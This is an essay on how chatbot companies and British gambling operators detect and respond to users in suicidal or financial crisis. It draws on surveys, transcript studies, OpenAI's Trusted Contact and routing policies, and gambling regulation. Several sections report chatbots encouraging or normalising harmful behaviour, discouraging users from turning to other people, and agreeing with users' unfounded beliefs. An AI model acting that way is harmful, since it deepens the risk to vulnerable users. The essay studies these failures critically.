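At 2:10 on a Tuesday morning, the widow is filling in a pension form when she writes that she can't see the point of going on. A minute later she pastes in a cash offer for her house and asks for a draft email accepting it. The offer expires on Friday. The evidence of a crisis is weak: the hour, a recent death and a sentence that may be about the form.

The chatbot should ask which she means. She answers that she means the form, and that her husband always did this sort of thing. The chatbot can then say something kind and help her with the form. It should also draft the email, but suggest that she send it after some sleep, and perhaps after a solicitor has looked at the price. She loses nothing by waiting until morning, and can still send it at once if she insists. Nothing she has written would justify contacting her sister, and a helpline number would be a poor answer to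 someone who has explained that she is stuck on a form.

Nine nights later she writes that she will be with him by morning and has left letters for the family. She has now expressed intent, given a time and described some preparation. The chatbot should put the pension aside, ask whether she is in danger right now and whether anyone is with her, and withhold anything that could help her harm herself. It should give her a crisis line and the emergency number, and offer to help her write a message to her sister.

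Her message is also strong enough evidence for a trained employee to read the conversation and, if she agreed beforehand, alert the person she chose. If she writes that she has already hurt herself and won't call anyone, there is a strong case for sending an ambulance without her consent, provided the company can locate her. By the following afternoon she may be asking about pension forms again, and the chatbot can go back to its usual tone, but her sister will still know what happened.

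### What people in crisis ask for

Ajmani and colleagues recruited 53 participants through Mental Health America, a non-profit, and asked each to write about one memorable crisis in which they had turned to a chatbot. Forty-four per cent had used it to vent and 19% to get advice. They turned to it rather than a person because they feared judgement (33%), had no professional or friend available at the time (32%) or didn't want to burden anyone (26%).

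Afterwards, 60% did something that research on crises supports. They used a coping technique that the chatbot had suggested (22%), sought professional care (20%) or talked to a friend or relative (18%). Nobody reported calling a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One participant became frustrated with this advice and went to sleep. Another described the chatbot as a bridge that got them through the night until they could ring their therapist.

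Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates, and they discuss the idea of a bridge. They think a good response makes a user more ready to take a positive step while calming any intention to do harm. The chatbot might ask her to name people who could support her, or let her practise what she would say to them.

These results probably make chatbots look better than they are. Everyone in the survey had chosen to use one in a crisis, 79% were satisfied with the conversation, and people whom a chatbot had badly harmed were less likely to be able to take part. Only four participants described being actively suicidal at the time. The absence of calls shows that giving someone a phone number often isn't enough to get them to call, but Ajmani and colleagues accept that helplines reduce the immediate risk for people who do.

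*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) is a larger survey that included more people who had been suicidal. It covered 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. 71% were in therapy or on psychiatric medication, so a complete lack of care doesn't explain why most of them used a chatbot. The most common reason, which 62% gave, was not wanting to burden or worry another person.

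The participants ranked six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves and partly want to do it. The favourite was to acknowledge what the person had said and then show standard crisis resources. Participants disagreed about immediately connecting the person to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% last. On average, people without recent suicidal thoughts ranked the three replies that offered resources or a handover 1.30 places above the three that continued the conversation. The gap was 0.54 places for people with such thoughts and only 0.07 for those with at least two signs of high risk.

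Varadarajan and colleagues see a tension here, because the people who may most need a handover want it least. But a score of 0.07 means that the high-risk group liked the two approaches about equally, so it doesn't show that they rejected outside help. They were also judging an imaginary conversation and might choose differently in a real crisis.

Suggesting that someone contact a friend may work better than suggesting a professional. Most participants (89%) had seen a chatbot recommend professional or crisis support, and nearly all of them approved, but the researchers found no link between these recommendations and contacting a professional. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with about twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. The survey can't show that the suggestions caused the contact, since people with supportive friends may mention them more often,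 prompting the chatbot to suggest them. Still, offering to help the widow write to her sister takes little effort, and the chatbot can also give her the crisis number.

### Going along with harm, or handing over a number

A chatbot can fail someone in distress by agreeing with whatever they say, or by giving them a phone number and disengaging. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 54% of participants recalled a chatbot encouraging or normalising harmful behaviour, discouraging them from talking to other people, or reinforcing an unfounded belief. This figure was 67% among those with active suicidal thoughts in the past year and 44% among the rest. Generic or repetitive replies were more common, reported by 81% of participants, and people who got them more often also reported more bad outcomes, such as feeling worse afterwards.

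*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 turns from chatbot transcripts instead of relying on people's memories. Some turns came from 386 conversations in which 110 study participants talked to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, once a week for four weeks. The rest came from 145 transcripts donated by users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika.

Another AI model sorted the users' messages into five kinds, including distress caused by an event and inner distress. It sorted the chatbots' replies into seven kinds, including advice, follow-up questions and agreement with a belief. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would best explain behaviour, to estimate how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message.

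When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was more likely to give advice than Replika, by 30 percentage points, and Character.AI, by 25. Replika mostly asked questions. Character.AI had no dominant response and was 17 points more likely than GPT-4.1 to give a reply with no substance, though its transcripts came from 112 characters. GPT-4.1 was most likely to agree with users when they stated beliefs about themselves or the world, which is when agreement can do the most harm.

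Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 also became less likely to answer inner distress with a follow-up question, by about eight percentage points a week. It became more likely to set a boundary, disagree or refer the user elsewhere, by about four points a week. Disagreement accounted for only 8% of that rise, and the rest came from boundaries and referrals.

Chu and colleagues studied distress in general, most of it well short of a crisis, and did not measure what happened to users afterwards. Donors chose which companion chats to share. The software also missed about two thirds of the replies that set boundaries, disagreed or referred users elsewhere, so the true rates are higher. A newer model may not drift in the same way. Still, the finding suggests that a company should test how its chatbot treats a distressed user in the fourth week as well as the first, especially if many of its users are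 recently bereaved and return every night.

A model can also become less engaged during a single conversation. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients and grade 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, a fully open model. As the clients disclosed more risk factors, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking. The clinicians' guidelines called for the opposite, since someone who has just revealed a past suicide attempt may take a less warm reply as rejection.

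In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, 2026). The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused outside help up to ten times and then changed the subject to medieval history. In 99.7% of the conversations, the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply, as California's law on companion chatbots would require.

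The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after a user first refused it. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. In all five comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner. The chatbots that stopped soonest were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers, and the user said they would rather keep talking to it. It answered, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," though it did ask whether the user was safe.

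Persistence alone is a poor measure of care. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referrals but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help, but rarely suggested talking to someone else. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help after a refusal, only 2% asked what was stopping them.

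Unlike real people, the scripted user never explained a refusal or changed their mind. Nepal and colleagues also tested the models without the extra safeguards that consumer apps may add, such as the crisis banner in Claude.

Training that teaches lay people to help someone who is suicidal typically includes asking about obstacles to accepting help. One of Varadarajan and colleagues' participants feared that if they went into hospital, nobody would look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's. Repeating a phone number wouldn't address that fear, but a chatbot could help the person think of someone who might stay with him, and could explain that a call to a crisis line usually doesn't lead to hospital. Researchers have yet to test whether such questions make people more willing to accept help, but asking once or twice takes little effort, so a chatbot doesn't need much evidence to justify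 trying it.

### Switching models without telling the user

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that moved sensitive or emotional messages from the model a user had chosen to one meant to handle them more carefully. It had some reason to do this, as OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, an older model that many subscribers preferred.

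OpenAI did not tell users each time it switched models. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch was temporary and worked message by message, and that users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had first presented the system as a safeguard for "acute distress", whereas Turley's description covered emotional topics in general.

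Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that many paying users were furious. They couldn't turn the system off, and it wasn't clear when it had stepped in. One complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a subscriber objected that they were paying for GPT-4o but couldn't keep a conversation on it, and that the replacement was more limited and disrupted their work.

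Switching to a more careful model for one message should be among the easiest steps to reverse, but a user can't object to a switch she doesn't know about. If the widow has talked to the same model about her husband for weeks and the tone of the replies suddenly changes, she may think she has said something wrong. A short notice that a more careful model wrote the reply would spare her that worry, and a button could let her return to the original model unless she has expressed suicidal intent.

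The best argument for secrecy is that people would learn from a notice which words to avoid. But users noticed the changes anyway, and many concluded that OpenAI was deceiving them. The system made this worse by acting on evidence as weak as an emotional topic, which can justify a kinder tone but hardly justifies overriding a customer's choice of model.

### How Trusted Contact works

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature that lets an adult user name one other adult, such as a friend or relative, whom the company may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of suicide. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the feature, and the help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* sets out the steps.

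The user enters the person's email address, and preferably a phone number, in ChatGPT's settings. The person receives an invitation that explains the role, and the feature becomes active only if they accept within a week. If they decline or don't answer, the user can choose someone else. The user can remove the contact later, and the contact can withdraw at any time.

If the automated system later detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to the contact directly and suggests ways to begin. Trained reviewers then read the chat, and OpenAI aims for them to do so in under an hour. If they agree that the situation may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or within ChatGPT. The message says that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way and asks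 the contact to check on them. It includes no transcript or details of the chat, and warns that the system may have misread the situation.

This design limits most of the harm from a false alarm. A human checks the software's judgement, and the warning gives the widow a chance to speak to her sister before the company does. The alert tells the sister one alarming fact but not what the widow wrote about her marriage or her gambling. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a user can stop an alert once the review has begun. That option would help someone who set off the detector with a line from a novel.

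The feature's slow response is a weakness. An hour's review could take up much of a suicidal peak, and at two in the morning the contact is probably asleep, so OpenAI is right to warn users that the feature is not an emergency service. The choice of contact can also go out of date when it matters most. If the widow had set up the feature in the summer, she would very likely have chosen her husband, who has since died.

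Many users may not know that Trusted Contact exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) reports that neither the reporter, who used ChatGPT, nor her editor nor several other users had ever received a notice about it. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either. When the reporter asked ChatGPT about the feature by voice, it replied that she might be thinking of another app, and it confirmed that the feature existed only after she corrected it. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact didn't yet work with voice conversations and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company described adoption as good but gave no figures.

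Someone who is already suicidal should not have to find a menu, choose a person and wait for them to accept. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that ideally all users would get the offer before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple but thought they might be harder to follow if she were very upset. People who had been suicidal asked in Whiteside's focus groups for this kind of arrangement, made in advance while they were thinking clearly.

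The psychologist Jennifer Lockman doubted that people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts would sign up, because they often believe they are a burden to others. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues supports that doubt, since many people turned to a chatbot to avoid worrying anyone. Offering the feature to every new user, as a doctor's surgery asks every patient for an emergency contact, would at least let people accept it without having to think of themselves as suicidal.

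### Calling the police or an ambulance

A user picks her trusted contact and agrees to what the alerts are for, but she has no such choice about a call to the police. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) commits the company to notifying the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people. For users at risk of self-harm, it describes offering crisis resources, encouraging them to contact other people and, in the most serious cases, advising them to seek emergency help, which leaves the user to decide whether to call.

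Two recent cases show why companies contact the police about threats to others. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a Florida woman who had told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun, and the police arrested her. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) discusses both cases in a study of 27 public documents from six American AI companies.

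They recommend that companies refer cases to the police only when other people are at risk, and send cases of self-harm to crisis support or emergency health services. American health privacy law lets clinicians tell the police about a patient who may harm themselves, so this is a proposal, not a settled norm. It is sensible because suicide is not a crime in most countries, and a police officer is rarely the best person to help the widow at two in the morning.

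Cheon and colleagues found that OpenAI was the only one of the six companies that limited referrals to risks to life or physical safety, and only if its safety notice takes priority over its broader privacy policy. Other companies used phrases such as "any person", which could include the user. None of them disclosed whether the user hears about a referral afterwards or which specific facts lead to one, so someone who is afraid of the police can't find out in advance what is safe to write.

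There is good evidence that such fears make people say less to professionals. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of therapy clients in which 70% of those who hid suicidal thoughts feared practical consequences, mainly being sent to hospital against their will. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. Young adults in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back because they didn't know when a counsellor had to report them. Patients in *Hopeless but supported in that hopelessness*, a British study, worried that their doctor would call an ambulance or tell their parents. One described this as losing the power to "decide who gets to know".

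In *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, young adults who had been suicidal described similar fears about text services. They worried that a message might bring the police, lead to forced hospital treatment or stay on some sort of record.

None of these studies measured what people tell chatbots. The closest evidence is that 21% of Varadarajan and colleagues' participants had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. If chatbots start calling the police about suicidal users, it seems likely that some of these people will stop confiding in chatbots too, and they may have nowhere else to go. How many would stop is unknown. Companies could learn something by comparing how often users mention suicide before and after a policy change, though news coverage of the change would also affect the numbers.

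A call without consent also has practical problems. The company may have only the person's email address and rough location. Cheon and colleagues also cite earlier researchers who warned that automated detection of suicide risk on social media can lead to confrontations with the police or needless detention in hospital.

But a company that relied entirely on advance consent would abandon people who had never chosen a contact. Suppose the widow has not set one up, writes that she has already hurt herself, and then stops answering. A trained reviewer who knows where she is should call an ambulance without waiting for her agreement, and should ask for a health team without the police if the area has one. She may be angry the next day, and the company should tell her what it disclosed and to whom.

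## What gambling regulation shows about stepping in

The widow writes almost nothing to her gambling site, but the site records when she plays, how long she stays and how much money she deposits. For years, British gambling operators have had to check such records for signs of harm and act on what they find. Researchers have tested some of the operators' methods on real customers.

### Identify, act, evaluate

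The Gambling Commission licenses gambling in Great Britain. Its *Remote customer interaction* sets out the rule on stepping in, Social Responsibility Code Provision 3.4.3. Most of the current version has applied to online operators since September 2022. They must monitor every account from the day it opens, act promptly when they find a risk of harm, and check whether the action changed the customer's behaviour. If it did not, they must consider what else to do. An operator that breaks the rule can face a fine, the loss of its licence or prosecution.

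A *marker of harm* is a pattern in gambling behaviour, such as chasing losses, that suggests gambling is harming the customer. The code requires operators to use at least seven types of indicator. The examples in the table come from the Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022). The last column assumes that the widow pays in £80 every night and never withdraws.

| Indicator | Examples | The widow's account |
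|---|---|---|
| Amount spent | High spending compared with other customers | £1,120 in a fortnight |
| Pattern of spending | Binges, rising deposits, large sums on payday | Steady, but every night |
| Time spent | Lengthening sessions, play overnight | Always between two and four in the morning |
| Gambling behaviour | Chasing losses, erratic bets, high stakes after a big win | Nothing unusual yet |
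| Contact from the customer | Anger, complaints about losing, requests for bonuses after a loss | None |
| Use of limits and similar tools | Refusing them, or setting limits too high to matter | She has set no limit |
| Account details | Failed deposits, several payment methods, winnings left in the account | She has never made a withdrawal |

No single row proves much, but together they would justify at least a message about what she has spent. The guidance cites research in which the highest-risk customers were much more likely to gamble overnight, and it sets operators the same standard of customer protection at night as during the day. Playing slots at two in the morning is probably a stronger warning sign than using a chatbot then, which people do for many ordinary reasons.

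The code also requires the share of customers an operator contacts to at least match the Commission's published rate of problem gambling for the games it offers. This stops an operator from setting its markers so strictly that it finds almost nobody. But contacts count whether or not they help, and software can produce them easily. In the first quarter of 2026, operators in the Gambling Commission's data made 5.2 million customer interactions, 32% more than a year earlier. Most were automated, and the number of direct interactions fell by 9%.

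### When a customer mentions a death

The Commission defines vulnerability in nearly the same words as the FCA and lists bereavement among the possible causes. In its guidance, the Commission describes vulnerability linked to life events as "often temporary". Operators do not have to ask every customer about recent deaths, but they must act on what they learn.

If the widow tells the site's support chat that her husband has died and that she has been gambling more since, the operator should check her account for other markers, monitor it closely and make sure it has suitable limits. The operator should close the account if it has serious concerns. As a warning, the guidance describes an operator that kept offering bonuses to a customer who had mentioned a recent bereavement and a struggle with gambling.

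The guidance covers starting and strengthening these measures in much more detail than ending them. An operator that follows it carefully will know what to do the week the widow mentions the death, but not when to stop watching her more closely than other customers.

### Acting before anyone has read the file

The recommended actions become more forceful. An operator can start with a pop-up or an email about spending, then telephone the customer and cut back on marketing. It can then require her to set a limit, impose a limit or a break itself, and finally close the account. It need not go through every step, and should start with a strong measure if the signs are already serious.

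Each gambling operator decides which indicators of harm count as strong. When it finds strong indicators, it must stop marketing to the customer and refuse her any new bonus. It must also have automated processes that act quickly, for example by blocking deposits until an employee has looked at the case.

The customer must be able to contest an automated decision. The code also requires operators to review how the automation worked in every individual case, but under the guidance they need to do a full manual review only if the customer objects. Someone who is ashamed of her gambling may not object even if the system has made a mistake. Still, a mistaken block does little more than keep her from playing slots for a few evenings, so it is reasonable here to act first and review later.

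Customers have less power than the regulator to hold an operator to these rules. Luke Ashton, a Betfair customer, died by suicide in 2021, and his inquest heard that the company's system had rated him as low-risk. His family sued, but in November 2026 the High Court dismissed the claim and declined to turn the Commission's code into a duty of care (Tupikova, 2026, *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair*). The lawyer Bethan Lloyd said the judgment matters mainly because it narrows when a court can find that an operator knew of a customer's disorder (Evans, 2026, *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*).

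If a company is liable only for what it knows, it has a reason not to look. The EU's proposed ban on some personalised pricing has the same problem. The British code weakens that incentive by requiring operators to look whether or not a customer could sue them. Chatbot companies have no comparable regulator in Britain that can take away a licence.

### Checks on customers' finances

Behaviour on one site does not show whether a customer can afford her losses. Since February 2025, operators have had to check public records, such as bankruptcies and court judgments for debt, when a customer's deposits over 30 days exceed her withdrawals by more than £150. The widow would trigger this *financial vulnerability check* on her second night.

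A more detailed *financial risk assessment* is coming. Rhodes (2026) explains in *Financial risk assessments update* that credit reference agencies will send operators an overall score and four facts about the customer: whether she has any defaults, multiple arrears, significant arrears or a debt management plan. The assessment will not affect her credit score, and operators may not use the information commercially.

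In the first stage, only the largest operators will run assessments. They will assess customers whose net deposits in 24 hours exceed £5,000, or £2,500 for customers under 25. When the system is complete, the thresholds for customers aged 25 or over will fall to £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days. The first stage has no start date yet. In November 2026 the Commission named the groups working on the details and promised a timetable at the end of the year, according to *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* (Tupikova, 2026).

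At £80 a night, the widow would never reach the first-stage threshold but would reach the final one on her 38th night. Even then, the assessment might find nothing, because she may not have missed a payment in the few weeks since her husband died. Credit records show money trouble that has already started, so they are a poor early warning of a sudden crisis. They can also make an old problem look current. Rhodes acknowledges that operators want to know how recent and severe the difficulties are.

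The Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) reports that agencies in the pilot could assess 97% of customers above the thresholds without asking them for documents. High spenders were also two to five times as likely as other consumers to have defaulted on a debt in the previous year. Both findings support using the checks to find people in trouble, but neither shows that the checks reduce harm. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments* (2026), describes the pilot as "beset by unresolved issues". In the early stages, the Commission will not punish operators that fail to act on an assessment, so some customers may give up financial privacy without getting any help.

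### A phone call about last year's losses

The best evidence that a company can help by stepping in comes from Norway. Since 2014 the state-owned operator Norsk Tipping has telephoned some of the customers who lost the most. Jonsson writes in *New research* that the employee begins by saying that the company is contacting the customers with the largest losses in the past year and that the listener is one of them, then asks whether this is a good time to talk.

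Jakob Jonsson, David Hodgins, Ingrid Munck and Per Carlbring tested the calls in a randomised trial published in 2019. They put customers from the top 0.5% by annual spending into 1,003 groups of three, matched by sex, age and net losses. In each group, one customer was due to get a phone call, one a letter and one no contact. Both the call and the letter gave customers feedback on their spending.

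The main outcome was *theoretical loss*, the amount a customer would lose on average given their stakes and the odds of the games. It is steadier than actual loss because it leaves out luck. Over the first 12 weeks, it fell by 29% in the telephone group, 15% in the letter group and 3% in the group the company did not contact.

Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues (2020) followed the customers for a year in *Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling* and found that the difference lasted. Theoretical loss fell by 30% after a call, 13% after a letter and 7% with no contact. These figures come from the roughly 600 matched groups in which staff reached the person they were meant to call. This may overstate the effect of the calls, because people who answer the phone and agree to talk may be readier to change than the customers matched with them. The study also counted only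 gambling with Norsk Tipping, so it missed any money that customers moved to foreign sites.

The calls may have worked by telling customers how much they had lost. Many had not realised, according to Science Norway's *Gamblers played and lost less after gaming company contacted them*. The caller did not need to diagnose anyone or ask about a death in the family, and customers could decide for themselves what to do with the information.

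Norsk Tipping now also rings customers who show signs of risky gambling. The WAGER, a research review, describes a newer study of 4,752 people who received such a call between 2022 and 2024. These calls are closer to what a bank or chatbot company would do, because they respond to current behaviour rather than a year's total. They are harder to evaluate, though. People contacted at their worst will usually improve afterwards even if the contact did nothing, so the company needs a similar group that it did not contact for comparison. The 7% fall among the Norwegian customers who were not contacted is a small example of improvement without contact.

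### Deposit limits and pop-up messages

Lighter measures have had weaker results. In 2019, Ekaterina Ivanova and colleagues published a trial with 4,328 Finnish online slots customers. Some saw a prompt to set a deposit limit, either when they registered or around the time of their first deposit, and others saw none. Over the next 90 days, the prompted groups did not lose less than the control group. Customers could choose any amount, and a limit of £1,000 a week makes no difference to someone who would have deposited £200.

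Few people act on such prompts once they have an account. In a study published in 2021, Robert Heirene and Sally Gainsbury tested messages encouraging limits on more than 26,000 customers of Australian betting sites. About 0.7% of those who got a message set a limit, compared with about 0.1% of those who did not. The messages clearly had an effect, but more than 99% of recipients still set no limit. Those who set one later bet less, though they may have been planning to cut down anyway.

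The Commission's guidance recommends personalised messages and cites a 2015 study by Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths. They compared two pop-ups that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on an online slot machine. The plain version gave only the number of games played. The other added that few people play that many, and mentioned common mistaken beliefs about winning. The longer message doubled the share of players who stopped, from 0.67% to 1.39%, which is a useful gain from a few lines of text, though nearly everyone kept playing.

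These studies tested general groups of customers, most of whom were not in a crisis, so they cannot show how a recently bereaved person would respond. But they suggest that operators should not assume that sending a pop-up protects customers. Since October 2025, British operators have had to prompt new customers to set a financial limit, and the Finnish trial gives little reason to think the prompt alone will have much effect.

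Under British gambling rules, a customer can lower her limit at once, but an increase takes effect only after 24 hours, and only if she still wants it. This rule deserves wider use because the delay gives a late-night urge time to pass, and she does not have to explain herself to anyone.

### Self-exclusion

*Self-exclusion* is a person's own request to be barred from gambling for a set period. In Britain, anyone can register free with GAMSTOP, the national scheme for online gambling, and choose to be barred for six months, one year or five years. According to GAMSTOP's *Online Privacy Policy*, operators have to check their customers against the register every day and whenever someone tries to log in or open an account.

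A person who registers for self-exclusion cannot cancel before the minimum period ends. If she could, she would be most likely to cancel during the urge she wanted protection from. The widow might register on a Sunday afternoon after opening her bank statement, and the block would still be in place on Tuesday night. She has to decide only once, when she can think more clearly, instead of having to resist turning the block off every night.

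After six months, the block stays in place until she asks GAMSTOP to remove it and waits 24 hours. People who choose a five-year block can also have it renew automatically. This is a good model for ending protection, because it doesn't lapse on an arbitrary date she may have forgotten, but she can leave once the agreed period is over.

A record of self-exclusion lasts much longer than the exclusion itself. Under the 2025 version of GAMSTOP's *Privacy Policy*, operators can see that someone was self-excluded for up to seven years after the exclusion ends, and GAMSTOP then archives the data for another seven. A six-month exclusion can therefore stay on record for fourteen and a half years. Operators have some reason to be careful with a returning customer, but someone who used the scheme to get through one bad winter may not expect gambling companies to know about it years later.

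Total registrations with GAMSTOP have passed 562,000, according to Track360's *Responsible Gambling Statistics 2026*. That total includes people whose exclusion has since ended. GAMSTOP's *Online Terms of Use* warns that the scheme cannot stop registered people from using sites outside it. GAMSTOP estimates that about 8% of them have gambled on unlicensed sites, according to Focus Gaming News' *Sharp rise in gambling self-exclusions among younger people in the UK*. Some of these sites advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop casinos".

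The true share could be higher. In a Swedish survey of about 1,000 online gamblers, published in 2020, 38% of those who had used the national self-exclusion scheme said they had gambled anyway. Only about 70 people in the survey had used the scheme, so the figure is rough. People who sign up already want to stop, so it is also hard to tell how much the block itself helps. The block still seems worth having, because having to search for an unlicensed casino gives people time to change their minds. But those who use one lose the protection of the British rules.

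### How long gambling problems last

Studies that follow people over time suggest that problem gambling is less lasting than a five-year exclusion might imply. In 2008, Debi LaPlante and colleagues reviewed five such studies of gamblers who were not in treatment. They found no support for the common belief that people with gambling problems cannot recover, or that those with more severe problems are less likely to improve.

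In 2006, Wendy Slutske reported a similar finding from two national surveys in the United States. More than a third of people who had ever met the criteria for pathological gambling had no symptoms in the past year, and most of them had never sought treatment. Researchers in Ontario followed about 4,100 adults from 2006 to 2011. Gambling problems commonly lasted about a year, but many people relapsed, and an earlier problem was among the best predictors of a later one.

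Some of the movement may come from the questionnaires. A person who scores just above the cut-off one year and just below it the next counts as recovered, though her life may have hardly changed. Each study also included few problem gamblers, because most adults don't have a gambling problem. Even so, the findings agree well enough to show that a marker of harm from four years ago isn't a reliable guide to someone's gambling today.

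A past gambling problem is still some evidence of risk, so an operator might sensibly offer a returning customer a low deposit limit. But when operators share information about her, they can keep her out for five years, which is a much harsher restriction.

### A list that operators share

A customer who loses her account at one site can open another elsewhere within minutes. In 2020 the Commission therefore challenged the industry to create a "single customer view", which would let operators warn one another about people at risk. The result is GamProtect. The *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2023) from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes its design.

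The process starts when a customer tells an operator that she has a gambling problem, is seeking help for one, will harm herself or someone else, has a medical condition that means she should not gamble, or wants to stop for good because of gambling problems. An earlier draft also covered customers whose gambling had put them in debt or disrupted their work or family life, but the operators narrowed the list.

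Once staff have confirmed the statement, the operator closes her account and shares her name, date of birth, postcode, email address and telephone number through the system. The other operators look for a match and close any accounts she has with them. She gets an email about each closure. Arron writes in *Will GamProtect benefit the industry and vulnerable players* that the first operator also gives GamProtect the reason for the closure. Under the design in the ICO's report, the other operators do not receive the reason, though they might if the first operator closed down or left the scheme.

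Withholding the reason protects her less than it seems to, because everyone in the scheme knows that people are listed only for one of five reasons, all of which suggest a gambling problem or a crisis. The ICO therefore advised operators to treat the shared details as health data, which the law protects more strictly.

GamProtect is still small. Miller (2024) reported in *GamProtect Launch Event* that it had flagged 5,527 people by September 2024, and that 88% of them matched a customer of at least one operator. The Gambling Commission reported 12,778 people on the register by 20 March 2026 in *GamProtect*, a reply to a freedom of information request, but held no data on how often the system had blocked anyone. The high match rate shows that vulnerable customers often hold several accounts, so warning only one operator would leave a large gap. The rate does not measure whether people gambled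 less after losing all their accounts.

The duration is harder to defend. When the ICO was advising on the scheme, the plan was for the first operator to close the account for two years. The operators later extended this to five, and the ICO did not review the change. It had already criticised the draft retention policy for not explaining why its periods were appropriate. According to Payment Expert's *Why Britain's gambling operators share health data between rivals but not fraud* (2026), GamProtect's privacy notice allows matching for an initial five years and for as long as 35, followed by a seven-year archive. The data of a woman who joined the list at 54 could therefore be kept until she was 96.

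Before then, her main way off the list is her legal right to object. If she objects, the operators must stop using her data or show a compelling reason to continue, and the ICO advised them that this reason must be stronger than their original justification. But she has to write to them herself to object. A periodic review would suit the evidence on recovery better, because she could benefit from it without knowing about an obscure right.

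Suppose in the third week the widow loses £400 in one night and tells the support chat she is going to kill herself. The operator should get her help and stop her gambling. Closing her other accounts for the next few months would also make sense. But an intense suicidal state usually passes within hours, and her gambling may stop once the worst of her grief has passed, while the shared flag lasts for at least five years. If she had said nothing and registered with GAMSTOP, she could have chosen six months. Customers who learn of this difference have a reason not to tell an operator they are suicidal.

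### What a chatbot provider can borrow

Gambling operators have an advantage over chatbot companies because money is easy to measure. An auditor can confirm that the widow deposited £80, and a £50 limit stops her at £50. A chatbot provider cannot set a similar limit on despair. It can count her messages and the hours she spends, but a long conversation at night may be harming her or may be getting her through to morning. A minimum number of interventions, like the one in the gambling code, would also be risky for chatbots. There is no independent survey of how many of their users are in crisis, and because so few are, a quota would mostly add false alarms.

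The cycle itself carries over well to chatbots. A provider should decide in advance what it expects a response to change, and check what happened before repeating it. A chatbot that keeps giving the same helpline number is like an operator that sends a third pop-up to a customer who ignored the first two. The Norwegian trial suggests trying something more specific. A chatbot could tell the widow that she has written to it after 2 a.m. on eleven of the last fourteen nights, and ask what she makes of that. This describes her own use without guessing at her mental health, though nobody has shown that it would help as much as telling gamblers how much money they have lost.

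The rule on bonuses applies even more directly to companion apps. When a customer shows strong signs of harm, a gambling operator must stop encouraging her to gamble, even if it doesn't yet know what is wrong. A companion app could likewise stop sending "I miss you" messages and offers of paid upgrades to a user who shows signs of distress, since she would miss only advertising if the signs turned out to be false.

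Chatbot users could also make some choices in advance, as gamblers do when they sign up for self-exclusion. The widow might ask her chatbot not to help her accept offers for the house after midnight, with a day's delay before she can change the setting. But she should not be able to lock herself out of the chatbot altogether, and the provider should not close her account as the last of its escalating responses. A gambler in crisis is usually safer without slots, but a chatbot user who is suicidal at two in the morning may have no one else to talk to. The widow would also lose access to the pension forms she keeps there.

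Sharing flags between companies is the gambling measure that would help chatbot users least. GamProtect addresses a known problem, which is that someone turned away by one casino can lose the same money at the next. A suicidal user who opens a second chatbot is often looking for help, and that chatbot can respond to what she tells it without a warning from the first. If chatbot companies exchanged the names of people who had mentioned suicide, they would create a register of health information far larger than GamProtect's, and the people on it would have good reason to stop mentioning suicide to chatbots.

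## What lasting flags have done to people

For years, Canadian police recorded suicide attempts in a national database that US border officers could read. The result was close to a register of people who had attempted suicide, though nobody had planned one.

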